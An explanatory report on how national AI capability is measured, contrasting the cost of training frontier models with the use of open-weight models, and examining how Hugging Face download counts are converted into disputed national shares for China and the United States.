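# Measuring national capability in frontier AI versus use of open-weight models

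## How producing a frontier model differs from using one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has reached at the time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights (or parameters), and anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and these are usually called open-weight models. People who compare countries in AI use figures on both kinds of model, and on chips, money and companies.

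*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest website that hosts models for download. But in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the strongest model available to the public on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The best open-weight model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the American frontier.

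Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Downloads count copies of an existing model, and each copy costs the developer almost nothing. A test score reflects the work of making the model, which took chips, data, specialists and a lot of money. Many steps lie between making a model and downloading it, and a country can join at a late step without having taken any of the earlier ones.

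### From chips to a finished model

Most developers of strong models publish little about how they made them. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception, and the steps behind its Olmo 3 family of late 2025 are easy to follow. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, which is small compared with a frontier model, so its figures need to be read alongside those for frontier models.

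Training a model requires chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and their use is commonly measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. Pre-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 1.05 million GPU hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), or 1,000 chips running for a little over six weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025). In the same article, Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations, the size suggested by the trend of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI could hardly spare that many, since it also uses its chips to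 serve users and run experiments. The number of chips in a country therefore limits how much training it could do at home, and how close it gets to that limit depends on how many of the chips are used for other work.

In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers must first gather and filter this text. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, they used 5.93 trillion tokens, about 24 terabytes (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, best describes this stage. The EU's AI Act also uses this measure, placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

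Training compute converts into money by a short formula, which Denain and Wu set out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026):

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. For the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, utilisation of 15 to 35% in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs between $12 million and $56 million. The range comes entirely from differences in utilisation and rental price, which is a good reason to distrust any dollar figure for a training run given without them.

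A model can also be trained for far less. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents its model, which its makers pre-trained themselves, as "sovereign" and puts the whole of its training at about 250,000 GPU hours and €500,000. The training ran on A100s, the type of chip OpenAI used for GPT-4, and leaked figures for GPT-4 imply well over 200 times as many hours for pre-training. A country can therefore truthfully say that it has trained its own model while having spent far less than OpenAI did on a model that is now several generations old.

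A pre-trained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one with sample answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Before post-training, the Olmo 3 developers put the model through a short middle stage of two parallel runs, each on 512 GPUs, that took about a day and a half. Post-training then took about nine days. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers ran each part of post-training several times with different settings because theory offers less guidance here than in pre-training. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pre-training text.

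That ratio understates how much of the work now happens outside pre-training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely on longer post-training, synthetic data (text that other models write) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which regulators' counts often leave out. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used about 4.9 million GPU hours on the American supercomputer Frontier to generate synthetic data. Frontier has different chips, so those hours aren't directly comparable with the 1.05 million for pre-training. Generating the data emitted 675 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, against 647 tonnes for all the final training runs together, but this is only a rough comparison because emissions also depend on the power stations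 that supply each site.

Experiments cost even more. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 came to 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals, the shares were 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai) and 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax). The rest went to trials of ideas, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, but none of the three shares is close to half. The well-known $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only chip hours at market rates, so it greatly understates the cost of becoming able to make such a model.

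Spending at the frontier has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 for all purposes. Outsiders know less about staff. In its breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. No published figure measures what experienced staff know about which experiments to skip.

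### Release, and what the weights leave out

A developer can offer a finished model through an API, publish its weights, or do both. With API access, the model stays on its owner's computers and users send it requests over the internet. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro this way. In October 2026 the page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed it as a proprietary model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Raschka notes. Until then it could turn away any customer, but afterwards anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model without asking, and Moonshot could not recall the copies.

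Journalists and companies often call open-weight models open-source, which strictly means more than releasing the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under some licence. Few developers also share their training data and code. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, sets a stricter standard. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the data full enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. It allows developers to withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, but they must still say where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

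Critics think this asks too much. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, they argue that people have built thousands of derivatives of Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, without its training code or data-processing code. They also note that none of the leading commercial releases meets the definition. The critics are right that the weights are enough to adapt a model, but repeating its training takes more than the weights.

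Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of text, and the final values contain no list of the texts, their order, the filtering rules or the settings. Researchers can extract some memorised passages, but nobody can reconstruct the trillions of tokens of training data from the weights. Someone who had only the weights and wanted to train an equivalent model from scratch would have to assemble the data, write the code, find the chips and rediscover which of many possible choices worked. On Denain and Wu's figures, most research computing goes to that last task. The Allen Institute publishes the data and code for Olmo 3 as well as the weights, which removes much of the difficulty, but reproducing the model would still take more than a million GPU hours.

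Weights help a follower indirectly. The published files show the network's design, and the model can write training data for its successor. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works, and so should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. The sample of three companies is too small to settle how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead.

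### From a download to users

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it unchanged or adapt it. The usual way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as legal documents or text in a language the original developer neglected. The original is then called the base model and the result a derivative. Derivatives also include adapters (small sets of extra weights added to the base model), merges of several models, and compressed versions that run on cheaper machines. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counts derivatives by base model as a sign of which models developers choose to build on. Uploaders generally name the base model themselves, so a derivative can be mistaken for an original if its uploader leaves this out.

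Adapting a model costs much less than the training that precedes it. The EngGPT2 developers spent about 4,000 of their 250,000 GPU hours on post-training, or some €8,000 at their own rate. Post-training to a frontier standard costs far more, but a university or ministry can begin with roughly that much. Singapore has taken this route by building its flagship model, Sea-Lion, on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out.

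Running a model for millions of people also needs chips, for as long as the service lasts. The model's weights must fit in the chips' memory. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and a popular service runs many copies at once. One estimate in the Transformer article attributed 44% of OpenAI's computing to serving users. The natural measure of this work is the number of tokens a service processes, but only the service's operator sees that number. Some intermediaries that pass requests to many models publish their totals, and Meinhardt and colleagues list these with downloads and derivatives as the available signs of adoption. They add that no central source has complete data, since anyone can run an open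 model on their own machines.

### Four abilities under one name

A country's "AI capability" can mean that its laboratories can train a frontier model, that its people can adapt an existing model, that its data centres can run one at scale, or that it can control other countries' access to one. The owner of a closed model can refuse or drop a customer, and a government with jurisdiction over the owner can order it to. Governments can also restrict access to the hardware used to train models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment for making those chips. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses that model, but it can still keep its next model closed.

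Suppose a laboratory in country A trains a frontier model on chips it rents in country B, then publishes the weights. Country B has large data centres and cheap electricity but no laboratory, and its cloud companies offer the model unchanged to the whole region. In country C, a university with a few dozen chips fine-tunes the model for the national language. Country D has the world's only factory for a component of B's chips. A can train a model, but it relies on B for machines and can no longer stop anyone from using what it made. B can run the model and C can adapt it. D's government can cut off the supply to all of them by forbidding sales of the component, though nobody in D has trained, tuned or hosted a model. Of these abilities, only training a model from scratch implies another, because a laboratory that can do that can also fine-tune one.

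Countries have mixtures of the four, and hardly any has all of them securely. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country can be self-sufficient in every layer AI depends on, from minerals and energy through chips and networks to data and models. They also observe that export controls have made governments fear being cut off, and that this fear pushes them to build capacity at home. A fine-tuned foreign model and a home-trained one protect against a cutoff to different degrees, but neither helps much if the chips come from a supplier who can stop selling them.

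Of the four imaginary countries, A would rank first in published tests of the strongest models and in counts of downloads by the developer's nationality. B would rank first in counts of chips. The university's model would count toward C in a tally of derivatives by maker and toward A in a tally by base model. D would appear in none of these figures.

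## How Hugging Face downloads became national shares

Hugging Face logs requests for files, but the requests don't identify the country of the model's developer. Researchers add the country after deciding which requests to discard and whom to credit with the rest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes these decisions in detail. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs, which are more precise than its public counts. The data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

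One calculation put Chinese developers' share of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 at 17.1% and American developers' at 15.8%, the first time China had led. Two other calculations, using Hugging Face data from overlapping periods, put China's share at 41% and 44.2%. Most of the difference comes from the counting methods.

### What the hub counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder that may hold dozens of files. The weights are often split into several files, sometimes in more than one format, and stored alongside short settings files. Counting every file would make one download look like many, so the hub counts requests for only a few chosen files. For most models, the counted file is config.json, which describes the network's design. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file counts as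 a download, including HEAD requests, in which a program asks for information about a file without fetching it. A server that checks at each restart whether its copy of a model is current can therefore add a download every time, even if it never fetches the weights again.

GGUF files, which people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers, are self-contained, so the hub counts each one as a separate download. Copying a repository with ten compressed versions therefore adds ten downloads. For datasets, by contrast, the hub counts all the files that one internet address requests within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

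In a forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the all-time download counts of popular models daily reported that some of them fell, though a running total should only rise.

### From requests to a usable count

Longpre and colleagues first removed same-day repeats by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. A server that restarts fifty times on a Tuesday adds one download, and another if it restarts on Wednesday. A 2026 revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that repeats on different days were kept because they are often the strongest available sign that someone is still using a model.

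This rule removes many downloads. One of the most downloaded models on the hub is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for use in search. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report by Hugging Face. That is about 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years.

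They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, mostly ones that only the uploader used. This cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4% of downloads, so it can hardly have changed any country's share.

The age limit matters more. The study's main figures count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Longpre and colleagues introduced this rule because a lot of software keeps loading old models automatically. Their example is OPT-125M, a tiny language model that Meta released in 2022. Automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. Without an age limit, those tests would keep adding to the American share until the vLLM developers changed them.

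But the one-year limit is crude. According to The AI Wire, thirteen of the 25 most downloaded repositories in mid-2026 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. Automated tests must account for some of those downloads, but so must companies that built a search tool on an old model and have had no reason to replace it. The limit excludes both. It also favors developers who release often, because each new model gets its own year of counted downloads. And it can treat an old model as new. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among models "created" in the year to August 2025, apparently because the limit uses the upload date and someone had uploaded the model again.

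The paper also reports results with no limit and with a six-month limit in place of the twelve-month one. With no limit, models from the early 2020s remained prominent in the later years. With six months, the trends were the same as with twelve but sharper. The direction of change therefore seems reliable, but a country's exact percentage is less so.

### Who gets the credit for a repackaged model

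If someone compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models and uploads the result, a study could credit downloads of that copy to either the uploader or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use them in different parts of their study.

To credit a download to the base developer, the analysis traces the parents that uploaders name on model pages back to a model with no known parent. The download counts toward that model's developer and the developer's country. If a page names several parents, the analysis follows the first. If it names none, the uploader keeps the credit.

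This choice affects a large share of the hub's downloads. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%). lmstudio-community publishes compressed copies of other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. The comfy and mlx-community accounts do similar work for image-generation software and Apple computers, respectively. Together the three accounts had more than 22% of downloads. Base developers leave most of this work to others. According to The AI Wire, the Qwen team had made 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub in August 2026.

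China's 17.1% share counts downloads by who uploaded the model. The table it comes from has lmstudio-community at the top, and that account would have few downloads if they were counted by who developed the base model. The study's charts of national shares over time do count downloads by base developer, so a Qwen model downloaded from lmstudio-community adds to the "international or online" group in the table and to China in the charts. The two methods can give very different results. Germany has 0.4% in the table, but Longpre and colleagues name it alongside China as a prominent contributor in the charts, probably because hobbyists have made so many versions of Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

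### More than half of the downloads have no country

Each organisation was assigned to the country of its headquarters, as given on its website. Groups that exist mainly online, or that have no main office in one country, were labelled online or international. Individual users were not assigned a country, to protect their privacy.

Unaffiliated users had 33.8% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and international or online groups had 23.8%, so 57.6% of downloads had no country. The largest national shares of all downloads were China's 17.1%, America's 15.8%, the United Kingdom's 3.6% and India's 3.4%. DeepSeek and Qwen account for about 14 of China's 17.1 percentage points.

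China's lead of 1.3 points is small when more than half of all downloads are unassigned. The American company behind the comfy account repackaged Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video generator, and its version had 1.2% of the year's downloads. The uploader rule counts those downloads as American. If they were assigned to Alibaba instead, China's lead would grow to 3.7 points. The United States could instead be ahead if the unaffiliated users include many more Americans than Chinese, but nobody can tell from these data whether they do.

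Later accounts tend to omit the conditions on these figures. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, which reports on an analysis by Stanford researchers, puts Chinese developers' share at 17.1% "of all downloads". The figure excludes models more than a year old, which include most of the hub's most-downloaded files.

### Measuring concentration

Longpre and colleagues also wanted to know whether a few models, developers and countries take most of the downloads. They used two measures from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

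HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, the index is 1 if one participant has everything and close to 0 if very many participants each have a small share. Squaring the shares gives the largest participants most of the weight. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is the average difference between the shares of two participants picked at random, divided by twice the average share. It runs from 0 (all shares are equal) towards 1 (one participant has everything).

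The HHI and the Gini can point to opposite conclusions about concentration. If four developers have 25% of downloads each, the HHI is 0.25 and the Gini is 0. Adding 96 hobbyists whose models nobody downloads leaves the HHI at 0.25 but raises the Gini to 0.96. A website where most uploads get almost no downloads will always have a high Gini, so the HHI is the better guide to whether a few leaders dominate. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found a Gini of about 0.78 even among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, where the top ten had 24.8% of the downloads.

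In 2021 the HHI was about 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers. (Longpre and colleagues give the two numbers in the opposite order, but the United States alone had over 60% of downloads, so the HHI for countries must have been above 0.36.) Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60% of downloads. After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions of it. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to over 50%, and the HHI fell, most steeply in early 2024. Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen took a growing share of downloads.

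The national HHI is about 0.23 when calculated from the shares for the year to August 2025, with each row of the table as one participant. This figure needs careful interpretation because half of it comes from the row for unaffiliated users, who have no common owner.

### Why China's share is 17.1%, 41% or 44.2%

The 44.2% comes from the public dashboard that accompanies the study. In the table reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Chinese models had 2.7 billion downloads in 2025 (44.2%) and American models had 1.7 billion (27.9%). Unaffiliated users had 13.9% and international or online groups 7.2%. The one-year age limit applies here too, but the rule on repeats does not. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) explain in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that the dashboard uses the hub's public counts, which include every download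 by the same user, and that some people download a model repeatedly to push up its count. Lambert and Brand also work mainly from the hub's public data.

The Decoder's table implies about 6.1 billion downloads of young models in 2025, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted for models of every age in five years. The period also differs, since the public dataset for *Economies of Open Intelligence* begins in February 2025. But the growing popularity of Chinese models in a later period would not by itself explain why the American share rose from 15.8% to 27.9%. The United States and China both gained at the expense of downloads not assigned to any country. Praas and colleagues point to a likely reason. Someone who uses LM Studio downloads a model once and then runs it from their own disk, whereas a company's server may request the same Qwen model from the hub many times a day.

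Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gave China 41% of downloads without stating how it counted them. *China is winning the open source AI race*, published by daily.dev, says the figure covers February 2025 to February 2026 and gives the United States 36.5%. Together the two countries account for 77.5%, which leaves 22.5% for all other models. Yet the Hugging Face report also says that models without a clear geographic base account for about half of all downloads over the hub's history. If both figures were counted the same way, the share of those models must have fallen sharply in that year.

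Hugging Face may have left out downloads not attributed to a country, counted repeat downloads, or credited derivatives to the developers of their base models, as it did for popular derivatives in a chart in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. The first explanation fits the figures best. Without the 57.6% of downloads not attributed to a country, the study's shares for the year to August 2025 become 40.3% for China and 37.3% for the United States, close to Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%. The dashboard, which counts repeat downloads, shows China much further ahead. The match could still be a coincidence, because the two sets of figures cover different twelve-month periods.

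| China's share | Source | Period | Repeats by one user | United States | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | One a day per model | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| 41% | Hugging Face | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Not stated | 36.5% | Not stated |
| 44.2% | The Decoder | 2025 | All | 27.9% | 21.1% |

A small invented example shows how far the rules alone can move a share. Suppose a hub has five models:

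- A company in country X published P this year. It has 500 requests, mostly from servers, which come to 20 downloads at one per user per day.
- An online group published a compressed copy of P, with P named as its parent. It has 50 requests, or 30 downloads.
- A company in country Y published Q this year. It has 300 requests, or 20 downloads.
- A hobbyist published a version of Q without naming Q. It has 150 requests, or 30 downloads.
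- Another company in Y published R four years ago. Automated tests request it 1,000 times.

| Rule | X | Y | No country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every request | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Count only models under a year old | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Also count one download per user per day | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Also credit base developers | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Credit uploaders again, but leave out downloads without a country | 50% | 50% | – |

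The second row follows the dashboard's rules on age and repeats, the third follows the rules behind the 17.1%, and the fifth is a guess at the rule behind the 41%. Depending on the rules, Country X has anywhere from a fifth to half of the downloads, and it trails, ties with or leads Y, even though the models and downloads are the same in every row. In the fourth row, Y would also have 50% if the hobbyist had named Q.

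### What a national share measures

China's 17.1% is the share of downloads, after these corrections, that went to young models uploaded by organisations headquartered in China, regardless of where the engineers worked or where the chips were located. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* acknowledges that this method cannot represent multinational teams, companies spread over several countries or repackaged uploads. It also warns against reading national shares as direct measures of geopolitical strength or commercial value.

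People still treat download shares as a measure of who leads in AI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that China was winning the AI race, and The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* cites the 41% figure in support. This reading has some merit, because developers who build on a country's models learn its tools and depend on its next release. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, by Kaffee and Longpre (2025), who also co-wrote the study, argues that governments have paid too much attention to closed frontier models and too little to which models people adopt.

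Closed models, including the strongest American ones, add nothing to a download share, however many people use them. Most of what people download from the hub is also far from the frontier. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, about an eightieth the size of the largest Olmo 3. Only a fifth of downloads of the most popular models that year were text generators. Image generators had a slightly larger share, as did models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search. A company could do very well on this measure with small, convenient models and never train a large one.

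Downloaded models also now come with less of what others would need to repeat the training. Up to 2022, 79% of downloads of popular models were of models with public training data, but by 2025 that share had fallen to about 40%.

### Where the downloaders are

All three shares assign downloads to the country of whoever made or uploaded the model. A student in Shanghai who downloads a Qwen model adds as much to China's share as a bank in Ohio does, so the share can't show how much other countries rely on Chinese models.

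Hugging Face knows roughly where requests come from. Organisations on its top plan can buy a log of every request for their own models, but not for other organisations' models, with the country and region of each request, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face used its own data to compare countries in a chart, and concluded that models and datasets typically get the most use in the regions where their developers are. If so, a good part of China's share comes from users in China. A public dashboard, *Hugging Face Repository Downloads Analysis*, lets visitors explore downloads by organisation, repository, country and date.

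Neither source uses the 17.1%, 41% or 44.2% figures to measure dependence on Chinese models. Location data would also have gaps. A firm in Jakarta that rents a server in Virginia would count as American, and an office that downloads a model once and copies it to two hundred laptops would count as a single download.

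## Qwen's lead in downloads, derivatives and served tokens

China's lead in downloads comes mostly from one company, the online retailer and cloud provider Alibaba. By March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, people had downloaded Chinese language models 1.15 billion times, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of those downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the 723 million for American developers.

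Lambert and Brand also compare how many derivatives, or new models, people build on each family and how much text each model processes on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Qwen leads by a wide margin in downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies are well ahead of it on OpenRouter.

### How Lambert and Brand count

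Their count covers about 1,500 models released after ChatGPT that take in text and write text. They leave out image generators and the small models that classify text or prepare it for search, because these can dominate download totals without much influence on how the technology develops. They assign each model to the United States, China or Europe according to where the organisation that released it has its headquarters. A Chinese company's version of an American model therefore counts as Chinese, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama and which had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026.

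The download figures come from Hugging Face and include repeat requests. For the period up to July 2025, Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for six leading developers. Since then, their own program has recorded the public counts every day. They removed abnormal spikes from the older figures but not from the newer ones. China's lead over the United States grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. Spikes could account for some of that growth, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 400-million increase spread over seven months.

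The totals for China, the United States and Europe (163 million) add up to 2.04 billion, which gives China's share:

1.15 billion ÷ 2.04 billion = 56%

*The ATOM Report* also puts downloads of all the tracked models at more than 3 billion and does not reconcile this total with its regional figures, so the 56% is best read as a share of those figures only.

This is much higher than the 17.1% and 41% in the studies of the whole hub, mainly because the list has no category for models without a country. It therefore omits hobbyists' uploads and most of the repackaged copies that online groups publish. Its three regions also exclude developers from countries such as India and South Korea. If only Chinese and American developers are counted, China has 52% of the total in the study by Longpre and colleagues, 53% in Hugging Face's spring report, and 61% on the public dashboard and in *The ATOM Report*,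 both of which count every repeat download. These four shares differ by about nine points, so most of the gap between 17.1% and 56% comes from how the counts treat everyone else.

China's lead is also recent. European models had most of the downloads in the period after ChatGPT's release, entirely because of the French company Mistral. American models took the lead in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3. Qwen passed Llama only in September 2025, by 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. More than nine-tenths of the Chinese downloads in the count came in the year to March 2026.

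Hugging Face's own figures show a wider gap. Its August 2026 report counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. That is about 290 million a month for Qwen, nearly twice the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for February. Downloads were growing, and Hugging Face probably also counted Qwen models that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as search models.

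News reports in the same week said Qwen had reached 3 billion downloads, but sources disagree on the period covered. Fortune (2026) wrote that Alibaba's models had reached this figure "in the past six months", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attributed the same claim to Hugging Face. But eWeek and *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describe the 3 billion as Alibaba's own cumulative total for all platforms. CCPIT adds that Hugging Face's figures exclude ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. The cumulative reading fits the other numbers better. Lambert and Brand's data imply roughly 700 million Qwen downloads before 2026, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion on that site alone. Reaching 3 billion in six months would have required more than a billion downloads from other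 sites.

### A lead built on small models

A model's name often gives its size, so Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and those with 7 to 9 billion for 33.8%. Qwen has 44% of the downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

In February 2026, six of the 66 Qwen3 models, each with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were downloaded 32.9 million times, counting their compressed versions. All the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai together were downloaded 32.8 million times.

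DeepSeek leads among the largest models, with 47% of the downloads of models above 250 billion weights. On 23 May 2026, five of the ten most downloaded models in that class were DeepSeek's, and Qwen had one, in tenth place. But the class as a whole gets relatively few downloads. Its top ten models together had about 119 million, while Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, had 206.8 million on its own.

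Downloads skew even more toward small models across the whole Hugging Face hub, which includes the search and classification models that Lambert and Brand leave out. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report, models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

Small models are cheaper to run, and automated tests download them repeatedly. Qwen3-0.6B runs on an ordinary laptop, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, needs at least nine H100 chips. Those who download DeepSeek-R1 are usually companies or laboratories that will run it for many people.

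A reader commenting on *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an article in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, argued that one copy of Moonshot's large K2 model on a cloud provider's servers could account for far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying an 8-billion-weight Qwen. The reader suggested counting tokens instead of downloads. Lambert replied that downloads were imperfect but still among the best measures available, and that work on OpenRouter data was under way.

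### Comparing models of the same size and age

Lambert and Brand's own answer to the size problem is the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. It compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release, b is the model's size class, and C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count in that class at the same age. A score of 1 means the model is level with the tenth-ranked one. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. They chose the tenth-highest count over the average because one extremely popular model can raise the average to about ten times the median.

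Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba released in early 2026, belongs to the class of 1 to 5 billion weights:

| Days since release | Downloads | Tenth-highest in class | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.80 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |

The download counts are rounded, so dividing them gives slightly different scores from the published ones (6.3 ÷ 1.5 is 4.2). The model kept gaining downloads, but its score fell after the second week because the tenth-highest count grew faster.

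OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads 180 days after release, for a score of 20.31. DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-weight model that reads text in images, had 21.4 million at the same age but scored only 2.30. The scores differ because each model is compared with others of similar size. The tenth-highest download count at 180 days was about 9.3 million among models of 1 to 5 billion weights, but about 1.06 million among those of 100 to 250 billion.

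That second class has few popular models, and several of the leading ones are old. Mistral published the two versions of Mistral Large on the list in July and November 2024, when people downloaded far fewer models. Total downloads in *The ATOM Report* grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a newer model has a much larger audience than those two had at the same age. gpt-oss-120b also scored 19.19 after a week, with 429,000 downloads. The same number of downloads would have scored 7 against the models above 250 billion weights, where the cutoff was about 61,000.

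It is still popular, with 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next model in its class. Lambert and Brand take its score, and a similar one for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, as a sign that American models remain relatively popular. That is fair for models of this size, but scores in different classes have different denominators, so adding them doesn't give a national total.

An early score can also be a poor guide to later downloads. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.59 at 90 days, with 648,000 downloads. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million downloads and ranked fourth among models above 250 billion weights. Either many users arrived late or an automated system started requesting the model repeatedly, and the public counts don't show which.

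### What people build on

Lambert and Brand assign each derivative to the base model its uploader names. They count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its base is a model they track, and they exclude copies that only repackage a model to run on personal computers.

The share of new derivatives that used a Chinese base model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the European share fell from 58% in January 2024, when many developers started from Mistral's models, to 4%. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, so other Chinese developers had almost none of the new derivatives that month.

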